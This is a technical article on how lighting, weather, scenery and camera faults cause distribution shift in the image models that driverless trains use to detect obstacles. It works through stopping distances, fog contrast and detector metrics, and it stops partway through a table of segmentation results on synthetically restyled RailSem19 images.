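# Distribution shift in camera-based perception for driverless trains: which environmental changes matter and how to test for them

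## Why driverless trains need cameras, and what distribution shift means

An automatic system starts a driverless train, controls its speed and stops it. Metro operators have run such trains for decades on tracks that the public cannot reach. An ordinary railway is harder to automate because roads cross it, passengers stand at open platform edges and animals stray onto it, so something on the train has to watch the line ahead. To do this, most designs rely largely on cameras and image models, which are programs that learn from labelled photographs to recognise rails, people and vehicles. These models work best on images similar to the ones they learned from. At night, in snow or on an unfamiliar line, the images differ and the error rate can rise. Engineers call this difference between the training data and the data in use *distribution shift*.

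### Grades of Automation and the open railway

The industry ranks train automation by Grade of Automation (GoA). At GoA1, a driver starts and stops the train, and an automatic system guards against excessive speed and missed signals. At GoA2, the train accelerates and brakes automatically, while a driver stays in the cab and watches the line. At GoA3, there is no driver, but an attendant stays on board to handle doors and emergencies. At GoA4, the train needs no staff on board.

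Britain's guidance on unattended trains, the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), reproduces a table from the European standard EN 62267 that assigns each task to staff or to a technical system. In the table, preventing collisions with obstacles and people is the job of staff up to GoA2 and of the technical system from GoA3 upward.

Metro builders meet that duty mostly by closing off the track with walls and doors. UITP, the international association of public transport, counted 64 fully automated lines at the end of 2018 in its *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020). They had 1,026 km of track, all on an exclusive right-of-way. About 77% of their stations had platform screen doors; the usual alternative is equipment that detects intruders on the track. The operator RATP Dev now puts the worldwide length at over 2,300 km, according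 to Railway Pro's *Study*. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* that restricted access lets the control system assume that the track is free. A metro train can therefore run driverless without detecting obstacles ahead.

Nobody can make that assumption on an open line. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki et al., 2026) describes a test line of about 20 km between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov in Czechia, with several unprotected level crossings. The line already has the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed and how far it may go. ETCS was not designed to detect obstacles, such as a van on a crossing.

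Many serious railway accidents involve people or road vehicles on the track. The European Union had 1,666 significant railway accidents in 2018, according to *A Review of Vision-Based On-Board Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation in Railways* (Ristić-Durrant, Franke and Michels, 2021). Of these, 939 involved a moving train and a person, excluding suicides, and another 442 happened at level crossings.

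Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners have since reported that GoA4 is technically possible on regular infrastructure (Claij, 2026, *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*). This does not establish that perception is reliable in every season and on every line.

### How far ahead the cameras must reach

A train's stopping distance runs from the appearance of a hazard to standstill. With speed v, reaction time t and constant deceleration a, it is

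d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the train travels while the system recognises the hazard and the brakes take hold. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. With illustrative values of t = 2 s and a = 0.7 m/s², a train at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) covers 56 m before it starts to slow and another 551 m under braking, about 610 m in all. Real values depend on the train, the gradient and the grip between wheel and rail.

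By similar triangles, an object of height H at distance d is f·H/d pixels tall in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A fairly long lens might have f = 5,000, which gives a field of view of about 22 degrees on a frame 1,920 pixels wide. With that lens, a person 1.7 m tall at 600 m is 5,000 × 1.7 / 600, or about 14 pixels tall.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Height of a 1.7 m person at that distance |
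|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | about 110 m | 77 pixels |
| 100 km/h | about 610 m | 14 pixels |
| 160 km/h | about 1,500 m | 6 pixels |

If a person 14 pixels tall is half a metre wide, their box covers only about 60 pixels. Bätz and colleagues count an object as "easy" only if its box covers at least 2,500 pixels (50 × 50) and little of the object is hidden. With the lens assumed here, a person's box is that large only within about 90 m, which is less than the stopping distance of a train at 40 km/h.

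Published camera systems fall in the same range. The review by Ristić-Durrant and colleagues includes a stereo system designed for reliable detection within 80 m, a high-resolution camera for objects out to 500 m, and an ultra-telephoto camera for watching the track 600 m ahead, which the review equates with the braking distance. Under the assumptions above, a train could stop within those distances from about 33, 90 and 99 km/h, respectively. The comparison is loose because the review gives no speed or braking rate for the 600 m figure, and because the distances are design ranges rather than measured detection rates.

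A longer lens puts more pixels on a distant person but narrows the view, so the track ahead can move out of frame on a curve. Some developers have therefore combined a fixed wide-view camera with far-range cameras on a panning mount.

The Office of Rail and Road expects detection to reach further ahead as speed rises, in line with the train's braking capability and so far as is reasonably practicable. That qualification matters at high speed, when braking distance often exceeds the range of the sensors and a train may hit an obstacle it has detected. Giannico, Nesti and colleagues (2026), who make this point in *Integrating Object Detection, LiDAR-Enhanced Depth Estimation, and Segmentation Models for Railway Environments*, see more use for on-board detection at low speed, in stations and shunting yards and at level crossings.

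A human driver faces the same limit. UA.News' *Britain urged to review manual level crossings after Amazon driver’s death* describes an investigation into a collision with a van in Kent, which found that a train at 90 mph (145 km/h) was 300 m from the crossing when it came into view. The train driver applied the emergency brake but still hit the van. On the assumptions above, the train would need about 1,240 m to stop and would still be doing about 130 km/h after 300 m. Even at twice the deceleration, it would need about 660 m.

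A car travelling at 100 km/h can stop in about 110 m, assuming the same two-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a plausible value for a dry road. Its driver may also be able to steer around the obstacle, whereas a train can only brake and sound its horn. Detecting an obstacle at 200 m instead of 600 m would still give the car enough room to stop, but it is far too late for a train at the same speed.

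### What the image model has to learn

The perception system has to locate the rails and work out which track the train will follow. It must also detect obstacles on or near that track, read signals, and find people and follow their movements, especially on platforms. It has to judge distance too, because a person beside the line at 50 m and one on the rails at 500 m call for different responses. Giannico and colleagues combine a network that marks the track in the image, one that detects objects, and one that estimates depth. Their software corrects the depth estimates with measurements from LiDAR, a laser scanner, and flags objects that overlap a widened strip around the track.

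Ristić-Durrant and colleagues call cameras essential because they show an object's outline well enough to classify it, which radar and LiDAR do less well. Ordinary cameras are of little use in tunnels or at night, so developers add thermal cameras, radar or LiDAR.

Older vision software used rules that programmers wrote by hand. For instance, rails are parallel and a known distance apart, so a program could search the image for lines that fit. Deep learning replaces most such rules with examples. People first annotate thousands of images, marking each object and naming its class. The network produces an answer for each image, a loss function measures the difference between that answer and the annotation, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. After many rounds, the network has learned features that nobody specified and that separate a person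 from a signal post in those images.

The weakness is that the features depend on which examples were in the training data. Giannico and colleagues found that their track network could produce broken or incomplete outlines when an obstacle lay directly on the rails, which is the situation the system exists to handle. They suspect that the training data contained too few such scenes. When the network fails this way, their software uses the last valid outline, a reasonable workaround because the track changes little from one frame to the next.

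### How testers score a detector

Testers compare the box a detector predicts with the box an annotator drew. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

The person at 600 m has a true box 4 pixels wide and 14 high. A predicted box of the same size, one pixel too far right and two too low, overlaps it by 3 × 12 = 36 pixels. Together the boxes cover 56 + 56 − 36 = 76 pixels, so the IoU is 36/76, or 0.47. With the common threshold of 0.5, this counts as a miss, even though the detector has found something in the right place. For the person at 110 m, whose box is about 23 by 77 pixels, the same displacement leaves an IoU of 0.87.

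*Precision* is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose the test images contain four people and the detector outputs five boxes. In descending order of confidence, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. A tester who accepts only the top two gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Accepting the top four gives 0.75 for both. Accepting all five lowers precision to 0.6 and leaves recall at 0.75, because the detector never found the fourth person.

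Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP. Some benchmarks, including RAIL-BENCH, also average over stricter IoU thresholds up to 0.95, which lowers the scores. The best detector that Bätz and colleagues tested reached an mAP of 35.1 out of 100 on easy objects and 16.7 on the hard level, which includes small and mostly hidden objects. AP gives a missed person on the platform the same weight as a missed person on the rails.

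### Distribution shift and its kinds

Each image x has a correct answer y, the boxes and labels that a careful annotator would give it. The training data follow a distribution P_train(x, y), which describes how often each pair occurs. The pairs that the train encounters in operation follow P_op(x, y). Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ. A test on images from the same source as the training data estimates the error under P_train, but the error under P_op may be different.

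A detector's overall miss rate can rise without any new conditions if the proportions of existing ones change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 1% of people by day and 20% at night, and that 2% of the people in the test data appear in night scenes. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. If the same detector is used on a service where 40% of the people appear at night, the rate becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%.

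The distribution can change in several ways, and it helps to split it as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). Here P(x) is how often an image x occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer y is given that image.

In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a person on a level crossing produces different pixels at night than in daylight, but is still a person. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) attributes this kind of shift to sensor faults and to outside conditions such as snow, fog and darkness.

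Bätz and colleagues probably measured a case of distribution shift. They took a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on 1,500 railway images. Its average precision (AP) for people, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, rose from 45.4 to 58.7, although it had already been trained to detect people. They attribute the gain to the different look of railway scenes, which is likely but not certain, since the extra training also taught the model how their annotators draw boxes. Its AP for bicycles fell from 6.9 to 4.4.

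**Semantic shift** occurs when objects or scenes appear that belong to no class in the training data. RAIL-BENCH has seven object classes: train, signal, signal pole, catenary pole, road vehicle, bicycle and person. A detector with only these classes has no correct label for a cow, yet livestock near the track is one of the cases that Gurnik and colleagues list for perception systems. The train still brakes if the detector labels the cow as a person, but it doesn't stop if the detector outputs nothing.

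**Concept drift** is a change in P(y | x), so that the same image now has a different correct answer. Suppose a railway revises its signalling rules so that a certain pattern of lights now permits a lower speed than before. The signal looks exactly as it did in the training data, so checking the image's appearance cannot reveal that the old answer is wrong.

Terms vary between papers. Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" for objects without a class and reserve "semantic shift" for unusual members of a known class, such as pedestrians in winter clothes for a model that learned from summer images. They also warn against equating shift with danger, since a model can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

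### Shift inside the operational design domain

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which the automated train must work safely. These conditions may differ from those in the training data. Suppose an ODD includes rain and darkness, but the training data contain many wet days and dry nights and hardly any wet nights. A run on a wet night is then a distribution shift inside the ODD. The operator has promised that the train can handle such a run, so failing to detect a person is a system failure.

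Suppose that the same ODD excludes heavy snowfall, and heavy snow begins to fall during the journey. The train is now outside its ODD, where normal detection is not guaranteed, but the system still has to recognise the change and respond safely, for instance by slowing down or stopping. A tester therefore checks for good detection on the wet night and for a timely reaction to the snow, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

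Ferreira and colleagues consider complete validation of a model impossible even within the ODD, because there are too many possible images. Testers therefore have to choose what to test, and to choose well they need to know which changes in the surroundings alter the image in ways that affect the model.

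## How light, weather, scenery and the camera itself change the image

The value of a pixel depends on how much light falls on a surface, how much of it the surface reflects towards the train, how the air changes that light, and how the lens and sensor record it. Conditions on a railway can change all of these. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the shifts that road vehicles meet into environmental, sensor and object noise. For railways, *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2021) lists conditions to check when collecting images, including fog, the position of the sun and dirt on the windscreen. It divides most conditions into a few coarse levels, such as strong, low or no fog, and gives little detail on how they alter the image.

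Poor image quality affects small, distant objects first. With the lens assumed earlier, a person 600 m away is about 14 pixels tall and 4 wide. A two-pixel blur is half that person's width, but it hardly changes the outline of a nearby platform.

### Light

On an unlit line at night, the train's headlamps supply almost all the light. *Autonomous Train Operation Obstacle Detection Based on Night Vision System* (Ćirić, Pavlović and colleagues, 2026) reports an illumination of 0 lux at the rural Serbian level crossing where they tested a night-vision camera. Light from a lamp weakens with the square of the distance. A hypothetical 100,000-candela headlamp would put 10 lux on a person 100 m away but only 0.28 lux on a person 600 m away, roughly the level of bright moonlight. An ordinary camera can compensate by exposing each frame for longer, which blurs movement, or by amplifying the signal,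 which also amplifies the noise.

Headlamps also change what objects look like. By day, a car on a level crossing has a visible body, windows and wheels, but at night it may be a dark shape with a patch of lit road in front of it. A reflective vest sends light straight back towards the lamp, while a dark coat returns very little. Ristić-Durrant and colleagues mention a system that detected people in warning waistcoats at up to 300 m, but the same range can't be assumed for a person in dark clothes at night. On a curve, the lamps point along the train's axis, so they light the trackside instead of the rails further round.

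When the sun is low ahead of the train, its light scatters inside the lens and adds a bright haze to the picture. Pixels near the sun reach their maximum value (saturate) and hold no detail. Objects against the glare appear as colourless silhouettes, which makes signals hard to read. Sun from behind the train can shine into a signal and make an unlit lamp look lit. Cappi and colleagues classify the sun's position as in front of the train, behind it or to the side, and point out that its direction can be calculated from astronomical tables. A tester who also has a map and a timetable can therefore work out which trains will face the sun on which dates.

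A low sun also lengthens shadows. An 8 m mast casts a shadow of about 5 m when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and about 90 m when it is 5 degrees above. Such a shadow can lie across the rails as a dark bar with sharp edges. Yan and Bengtsson (2026) warn in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* that a system with a single camera can mistake a shadow for an obstacle, because one image contains no direct measurement of depth. Missing a real obstacle is more dangerous, and this can happen when a person stands in deep shadow under a bridge, where they may be almost as dark as the background.

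*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) limits its first test domain for automated shunting to clear, sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., partly because of shadows and light levels. This is a sensible, low-risk way to begin testing, but good results in these conditions are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a winter afternoon.

At a tunnel mouth, the range of brightness is too wide for one exposure. Sunlit ground outside may be 10,000 times brighter than a dim tunnel wall, while an ordinary sensor covers a range of perhaps 1,000 to 1. When the train is inside and the exposure suits the walls, the exit becomes a white patch. An obstacle 600 m ahead may well be beyond the exit and therefore hidden in that patch. When the train approaches from outside, the entrance is a black patch for the same reason. After the train leaves the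 tunnel, the camera needs a few frames to adjust. If that takes half a second, a train at 100 km/h travels 14 m, which is small compared with its stopping distance. The camera loses its view of the line for longer before the exit, while the line outside is overexposed.

The headlamps of an oncoming train saturate the pixels around them, and the glare can hide a person standing beside the other track. Platform lamps create bright pools with dark gaps between them, so a passenger walking along the edge changes in brightness and colour. These changes mainly harm software that tracks people from frame to frame. Some LED lamps pulse too fast for the eye to notice, so a very short exposure can fall between two pulses and a lit signal then appears dark in that frame.

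### Fog and the loss of contrast

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera. They also scatter daylight into that path, and meteorologists call this added light *airlight*. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guidance on instruments, describes airlight as the main limit on how far away a dark object is visible by day. The farther away the object is, the brighter airlight makes it look, until it matches the sky behind it.

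Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. For an object against the horizon sky, Koschmieder's law of 1924 gives the contrast at distance d as

C(d) = C0 · exp(−βd)

Here C0 is the contrast at close range, and β is the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly the air weakens light per metre. Meteorologists define the visibility V as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β.

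At a visibility of 1,000 m, β is therefore about 0.003 per metre. An object 600 m away keeps exp(−0.003 × 600) = exp(−1.8), or about 17% of its contrast. The table gives the same figure for the approximate stopping distances of a car at 100 km/h (110 m), a train at the same speed (600 m) and a train at 160 km/h (1,500 m).

| Visibility | Contrast left at 110 m | Contrast left at 600 m | Contrast left at 1,500 m |
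|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 m | 97% | 84% | 64% |
| 4,000 m | 92% | 64% | 32% |
| 2,000 m | 85% | 41% | 11% |
| 1,000 m | 72% | 17% | 1% |
| 400 m | 44% | 1% | practically none |

Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so doubling the distance squares the remaining share. A car's camera keeps at least half the contrast at 110 m if visibility is at least about 480 m. A train that must detect an obstacle at 600 m needs visibility of about 2,600 m to keep the same share. Forecasters generally speak of fog only when visibility is below 1,000 m, so a train's cameras can lose more than half the contrast at 600 m in weather that forecasters call mist. Test results from road vehicles in "light fog" therefore do not apply to trains, even when the detector is the same.

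The figure of 17% is also too high for most obstacles on a railway, because it assumes a sky background. The camera usually looks slightly down, so it sees a person against ballast. Suppose the fog has a brightness of 100, the ballast 20 and a dark coat 5. At close range, the coat has a contrast of 15/20, or 75%. At 600 m with 1,000 m visibility, the difference of 15 shrinks to about 2.5, while airlight raises the ballast's apparent brightness from 20 to about 87, so the contrast falls to about 3%. If the camera maps the fog to grey level 200 out of 255, the coat and the ballast differ by about 5 grey levels, over a region 4 pixels wide. Software can increase the contrast afterwards, but this also amplifies the sensor noise.

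Koschmieder's law also assumes even lighting and evenly distributed fog along the whole path, but fog often gathers in cuttings and river valleys. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, automatic sensors measure how strongly air weakens a beam of light, which is close to visibility by contrast but not identical. Each sensor samples the air in one place, so a reading from a weather station some kilometres away may be wrong for the next curve in the track.

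There is also no reason to expect a neural network to fail at exactly 5% contrast, a threshold that comes from human vision. Even for human vision, WMO cites proposed thresholds ranging from below 1% to 20%. WMO also advises observers to use objects at least half a degree across, because smaller ones disappear sooner. A person 1.7 m tall at 600 m spans 0.16 degrees. A long lens magnifies that person, so the half-degree rule does not transfer directly to cameras, but a detector probably also needs more contrast when an object covers fewer pixels. A tester has to measure where the detector fails at different values of V, using objects of realistic size and brightness.

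At night, fog weakens the headlamp's light twice, on the way to the object and on the way back. In clear air, a person at 600 m appears 36 times darker than the same person at 100 m. Fog with 1,000 m visibility makes the distant person about 20 times darker still, or roughly 720 times darker in total. Fog close to the train also reflects headlamp light into the lens. Yan and Bengtsson describe this veil of glare and also halos around street lamps and vehicle headlights.

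A signal produces its own light, which crosses the fog only once. By Allard's law, the light reaching the camera is proportional to exp(−βd)/d², so moving a signal from 100 m to 600 m in the same fog reduces the light received by a factor of about 160. A camera may therefore still detect a signal at a distance where a person on the track is no longer visible, so reading a signal correctly does not prove that the system can detect obstacles at that range.

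### Rain, snow and hot air

Each raindrop is large enough to affect the image on its own. According to Yan and Bengtsson, raindrops scatter and bend light before it reaches the sensor, which darkens and distorts patches of the background and smears edges. Snow and hail make the brightness fluctuate and obscure outlines. Because these effects change from frame to frame, an average loss of contrast describes them poorly, and the WMO advises more care when applying its visibility formula to rain or snow than to fog.

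Rain also changes how the ground looks, even after the rain stops. A film of water makes ballast and sleepers darker and more mirror-like. By day, wet rails and puddles reflect the sky as bright bands. At night, the wet surface reflects most of the headlamp light forward, away from the train, so the ground looks even darker. Each lamp ahead also produces a long bright reflection along the track, which software that searches for bright parallel lines may mistake for a rail. Ćirić and colleagues' program separates the rails from the rest of the image using brightness thresholds that it can adjust. Their test at the unlit crossing was in clear weather at 18 °C, so it did not show whether those adjustments can handle reflections.

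In falling snow, the flakes nearest the camera cause most of the problems. With the lens assumed here, a 5 mm flake 2 m away is about 12 pixels wide in the image, nearly the height of a person at 600 m, even before blur enlarges it. If the flake is in the headlamp beam at that distance, it receives about 90,000 times as much light as the distant person. Unlike a person, a flake rarely stays in the same place for two frames, so comparing several frames can remove many of these specks, though it delays detection slightly.

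Snow on the ground covers the sleepers first and can then bury the rails. It affects track detection most, because the texture and the parallel lines disappear. A person in dark clothes may stand out better against snow than against ballast, so a test that scores only the detection of people could make snow seem harmless.

The program of Ćirić and colleagues treats an interruption in the rails as a possible obstacle, so it would flag a small snowdrift across one rail. Yan and Bengtsson cite draft Swedish rules under which a level-crossing detector must find a human-sized object but ignore accumulated snow. Giannico and colleagues fall back on the last valid outline of the track, which works for a few frames but is out of date after several hundred metres of buried track, particularly if the train has passed a set of points.

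Shimmer occurs when sunlight heats the rails and ballast, which warm the air above them unevenly and make light bend as it passes through. One pixel covers only about 0.011 degrees, so even very slight bending can shift an edge. The distortion builds up along the light's path, so a person 60 m away may look sharp while one at 600 m ripples and blurs. Shimmer harms long-range detection and any distance estimate that depends on the exact pixel where an object touches the ground.

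### Scenery, track and unfamiliar objects

The background changes continuously as the train moves, and a network can learn features of the background along with those of the object. Cappi and colleagues illustrate this with a set of photographs in which every cat is indoors next to a food bowl and every dog is outside on a green background. A network could separate the two by detecting grass. If nearly all the people in a railway dataset stand on lit platforms, the network may rely on the platforms and miss someone among bushes beside a rural line. The type of location, such as a station, city, open country, mountains or a tunnel, is therefore worth recording as a separate condition.

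A new route changes many small things at once, including the sleepers, masts, fences and crossing barriers. In another country, signals may also differ in shape and position, and the same lights can mean something else. Graffiti or a broken white border, both on Cappi and colleagues' list, may make even a familiar signal look different.

Seasons alter the same route. In summer, leaves cast broken shadows and hide people beside the track. In winter, bare branches reveal fences and houses that were absent from the summer images. Vegetation matters most on the inside of a curve, where it cuts off the line of sight. If the nearest obstruction stands a metres from the centre of a curve with radius R, the camera can look along the track for a distance of about

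L = √(8·R·a)

For R = 1,000 m and a = 4 m, this gives about 180 m. If a hedge grows one metre closer to the track, the distance falls to about 155 m, and a better image model cannot recover the lost view. To keep 600 m of track in view with the same 4 m of clearance, the curve would need a radius of more than 11 km.

Curves can weaken track recognition even where nothing blocks the view. Giannico and colleagues saw less accurate track outlines on sharp curves and steep slopes, but considered such places rare because railways usually have large curve radii. However, Wiesbrock (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that regional lines generally have many more curves than high-speed lines. An average over a whole network can therefore understate the problem for a train that runs only on one winding branch line.

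The condition of the track also changes its appearance. Frequent traffic polishes the top of a rail into a bright line. Rails on a little-used siding rust to a brown close to that of the ballast, and weeds cover the sleepers. Where a polished main track and a rusty siding run side by side, a network might mark the main track as the train's path even though the points lead into the siding. Track works add further confusion, with missing rails, spare rails lying next to the track, machines, temporary lights and people working close to passing trains.

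Passing objects hide others from the camera. Cappi and colleagues list poles, bridges, birds, plastic bags, flying tarpaulins and crossing trains as examples. A crossing train can hide a whole platform and then, within a second or two, reveal a person who has stepped onto the track behind it.

A detector may have no class for fallen trees, rocks or lost cargo, just as it may have none for a cow on the track. Ferreira and colleagues also mention an overturned truck, which the model may fail to recognise because of its unusual position, even though it has a class for trucks. Yan and Bengtsson argue that a level-crossing detector should ignore cardboard boxes, newspapers and umbrellas that nobody is holding, because needless stops have a cost. The system therefore has to tell light objects from heavy ones using camera images, which don't record weight, and it may not have learned to recognise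 either kind.

### The camera and its mounting

The camera usually sits behind a pane of glass that protects it from the weather. Dirt on the glass is too close to be in focus, so a speck dims and blurs a broad patch of the image. The patch stays in the same place in the image as the scenery moves. If it covers the point where the rails meet the horizon, it can dim and blur distant obstacles for the whole journey without affecting nearby scenery.

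A water droplet bends light like an extra lens and puts part of the image out of focus. Condensation blurs a larger area, and snow or ice can block the camera's view completely. Yan and Bengtsson add that hail can crack a lens and cold can disturb the camera's optics and mechanics. They recommend covers and heating, which prevent some of these failures. Testers should also run the cold-weather tests with the heater off, since it can fail.

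As the train runs forward, trackside objects move outwards in the image, and those close to the train blur. At 100 km/h, an object 50 m ahead and 5 m to one side of the camera's axis moves by nearly 6 pixels during a 20-millisecond exposure. An object 600 m ahead and 2 m to the side moves by less than a tenth of a pixel, so forward motion does not visibly blur distant obstacles.

Vibration is worse for distant obstacles because rotating the camera shifts near and far objects by the same number of pixels. A rotation of one degree per second smears the image by about 1.7 pixels in 20 milliseconds, which is almost half the width of a person at 600 m. A lens with one fifth of the focal length would reduce the smear to about a third of a pixel, but it would shrink the person to less than 3 pixels tall. Darkness worsens the blur because it requires longer exposures.

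Shocks and repairs can also change the camera's direction slightly. This affects programs that estimate distance from the point where an object touches flat ground, as Ćirić and colleagues do with a geometric mapping from the image to the ground. For a camera 2.5 m above the track, the base of an object 600 m away is only 0.24 degrees below the horizon. If the camera has tilted by 0.1 degrees since its last calibration, the program will estimate the distance as about 420 m or 1,030 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. The overestimate could delay braking even if the detector has drawn a perfect box around the object. Systems with several cameras face a similar problem, because they must match the same point in different images.

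Ageing changes the image more slowly. The protective pane gathers fine scratches, seals let in moisture, and focus may drift. Ferreira and colleagues list defective pixels, shifted pixels and random noise among the sensor faults that alter a model's input. A single defective pixel is unlikely to hide a person, but a gradual haze lowers contrast across the whole image, much as thin fog does.

Replacing the camera with another model can change several properties of the image at once. A substitute with half the focal length in pixels would show a person at 600 m about 7 pixels tall instead of 14. Even at the same resolution, it may render colours differently, sharpen edges more strongly or compress images in another way. A software update to the existing camera can also change colour, sharpening and compression. Cappi and colleagues ask operators to use the same sensors in service as for data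 collection and, if there are differences, to estimate their effect. They also note that developers can reduce finer images to the resolution of the camera in service. Enlarging coarser images cannot restore detail that the original camera never recorded.

### How long changes last, and which occur together

A tunnel exit, an oncoming headlamp or a splash of dirty water changes the image within a second. Software that uses information from earlier frames can compensate for a brief loss of usable images, but it can also keep classifying the track as clear after the situation has changed. At 100 km/h, the train travels 28 m every second that this continues. Testers therefore need video that includes the moment of change, because separate photographs from inside and outside a tunnel would not show the camera adjusting.

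Fog, rain and darkness usually last from minutes to hours, which gives a system time to respond, but they can affect every train in a region at the same time. Leaves and lying snow stay for weeks or months, so a field trial from May to September can collect many images without capturing any bare trees or snow.

Slow changes, such as a pane clouding over across two years, are easy to miss because images from consecutive days look alike. Comparing current images with those from the day of installation could reveal such changes, if the operator has kept the old images and photographs the same place in similar light. A new camera or a new type of signal causes a permanent change on a known date, so the operator at least knows when to test again.

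Environmental changes usually occur together. Wiesbrock models the operating conditions of an automatic train as groups of interdependent factors. The people and vehicles in a scene depend on the weather, and the scenery depends on the type of track. In his example, one would not expect skiers in a hot, dry region. A conventional catalogue can rule out impossible pairs, but it cannot represent how likely the possible ones are, such as warm days being more likely in summer.

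Ignoring links between conditions can make a combination of them look far too rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains during 8% of operating hours and droplets cover part of the camera's pane during 2%. If the two were independent, they would occur together during 0.16% of operating hours. If the droplets come from the rain, they occur together during close to 2%, more than ten times as often.

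These changes often occur together. Winter brings long nights, a low sun, snow, ice on the pane and thick clothing. Fog often forms during clear nights and lasts into the morning, when trains are still using headlamps or heading into a rising sun. Rain brings wet rails, a dark sky, droplets on the pane and passengers under umbrellas. On hot afternoons, heat shimmer coincides with dense vegetation and hard shadows. The effects can also multiply. When headlamps are the light source in fog, distance and droplets together make a person hundreds of times darker. Separate tests on a clear night and in fog at noon would not reproduce that loss of brightness.

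The durations in the following table are rough because they depend on the climate, the line and how often staff clean and check the cameras.

| Change | Mechanism | Task most affected | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night with headlamps only | Little light at long range, more noise or blur | Detecting distant people and objects | Hours, every day |
| Low sun | Glare, saturated pixels, silhouettes | Reading signals, detecting obstacles | Minutes to hours, on predictable dates |
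| Shadow | False edges on the track, dark people | Detecting obstacles | Seconds under a bridge, hours in a cutting |
| Tunnel entry or exit | Scene exceeds the sensor's brightness range | Detecting obstacles beyond the portal | Seconds |
| Oncoming headlamps | Saturation and glare | Detecting people beside the other track | Seconds |
| Platform lighting | Uneven brightness and colour, pulsing lamps | Following people, reading signals | Each station stop after dark |
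| Fog | Scattering and airlight reduce contrast | Detecting distant obstacles | Hours |
| Rain and wet track | Smeared edges, dark ground, reflections | Finding the track, detecting obstacles | Minutes to hours |
| Falling snow | Bright specks near the camera, covered outlines | Detecting distant obstacles | Minutes to hours |
| Lying snow | Rails and sleepers disappear | Finding the track | Days to months |
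| Heat shimmer | Uneven air bends light | Long-range detection, judging distance | Hours on hot days |
| Vegetation | Blocked view, changed background | Detecting obstacles on curves | Weeks to months |
| New route or country | Unfamiliar backgrounds and signals | Reading signals, detecting obstacles | Permanent |
| Track works | Missing or extra rails, temporary lights | Finding the track, reading signals | Days to months |
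| Rusty or overgrown track | Rails blend into the ground | Finding the track | Months to years |
| Curve or passing train | Line of sight blocked | Detecting obstacles and people | Seconds |
| Unfamiliar object | No matching class or an unusual appearance | Detecting and classifying obstacles | Until someone removes it |
| Dirt, droplets or ice | Blurred or blocked part of the image | Every task in that part of the image | Minutes to days |
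| Vibration | Rotation smears the image | Detecting distant obstacles | Fractions of a second, recurring |
| Camera out of alignment | Pixels no longer match the assumed directions | Judging distance, matching several sensors | Until recalibration |
| Ageing camera | Haze, defective pixels, drifting focus | Detecting distant obstacles | Develops over years |
| Different camera model | New scale, colours, noise and compression | Every task | Permanent |

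## Which changes have been measured to hurt detection most

The two railway studies that scored darkness separately both found it the most harmful condition overall among those they tested. Few railway studies have run a network on images from each condition and counted its errors, and those that have differ in their networks, their metrics and how they define night or fog. Such tests are needed because optics can predict how much contrast fog removes at 600 m, but not how many people a given network will then miss.

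### Siemens' redrawn test images

In *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*, Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher (2023) of Siemens report class-by-class results for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as rail track, human or vehicle on rails. They trained PSPNet, a 2017 design, on 7,140 of the 8,500 images in RailSem19, a public collection of views from the front of trains and trams, and tested it on the other 1,360. For segmentation, IoU compares the pixels that the network assigns to a class with the pixels that truly belong to it. The network's average IoU over 19 classes was 0.65.

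RailSem19 does not show every place in every kind of weather, so the team redrew the test images with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other learns to tell them from real photographs. The generating network takes as input a map of each pixel's class and, for each region, a style vector, which is a short list of numbers that describes the region's appearance. The map stays the same, so rails and people remain where they were and the original labels still apply.

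The team sorted the style vectors of the training images into ten clusters and picked centres that looked cloudy, sunny, dark or snowy. To change the light, they replaced only the sky's vector and had the network redraw the whole scene. To add snow, they replaced the vectors of every class. The table gives the IoU for eight of the 19 classes.

| Class | Original | Cloudy | Sunny | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
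| Rail track | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Trackbed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Vehicle on rails | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Human | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
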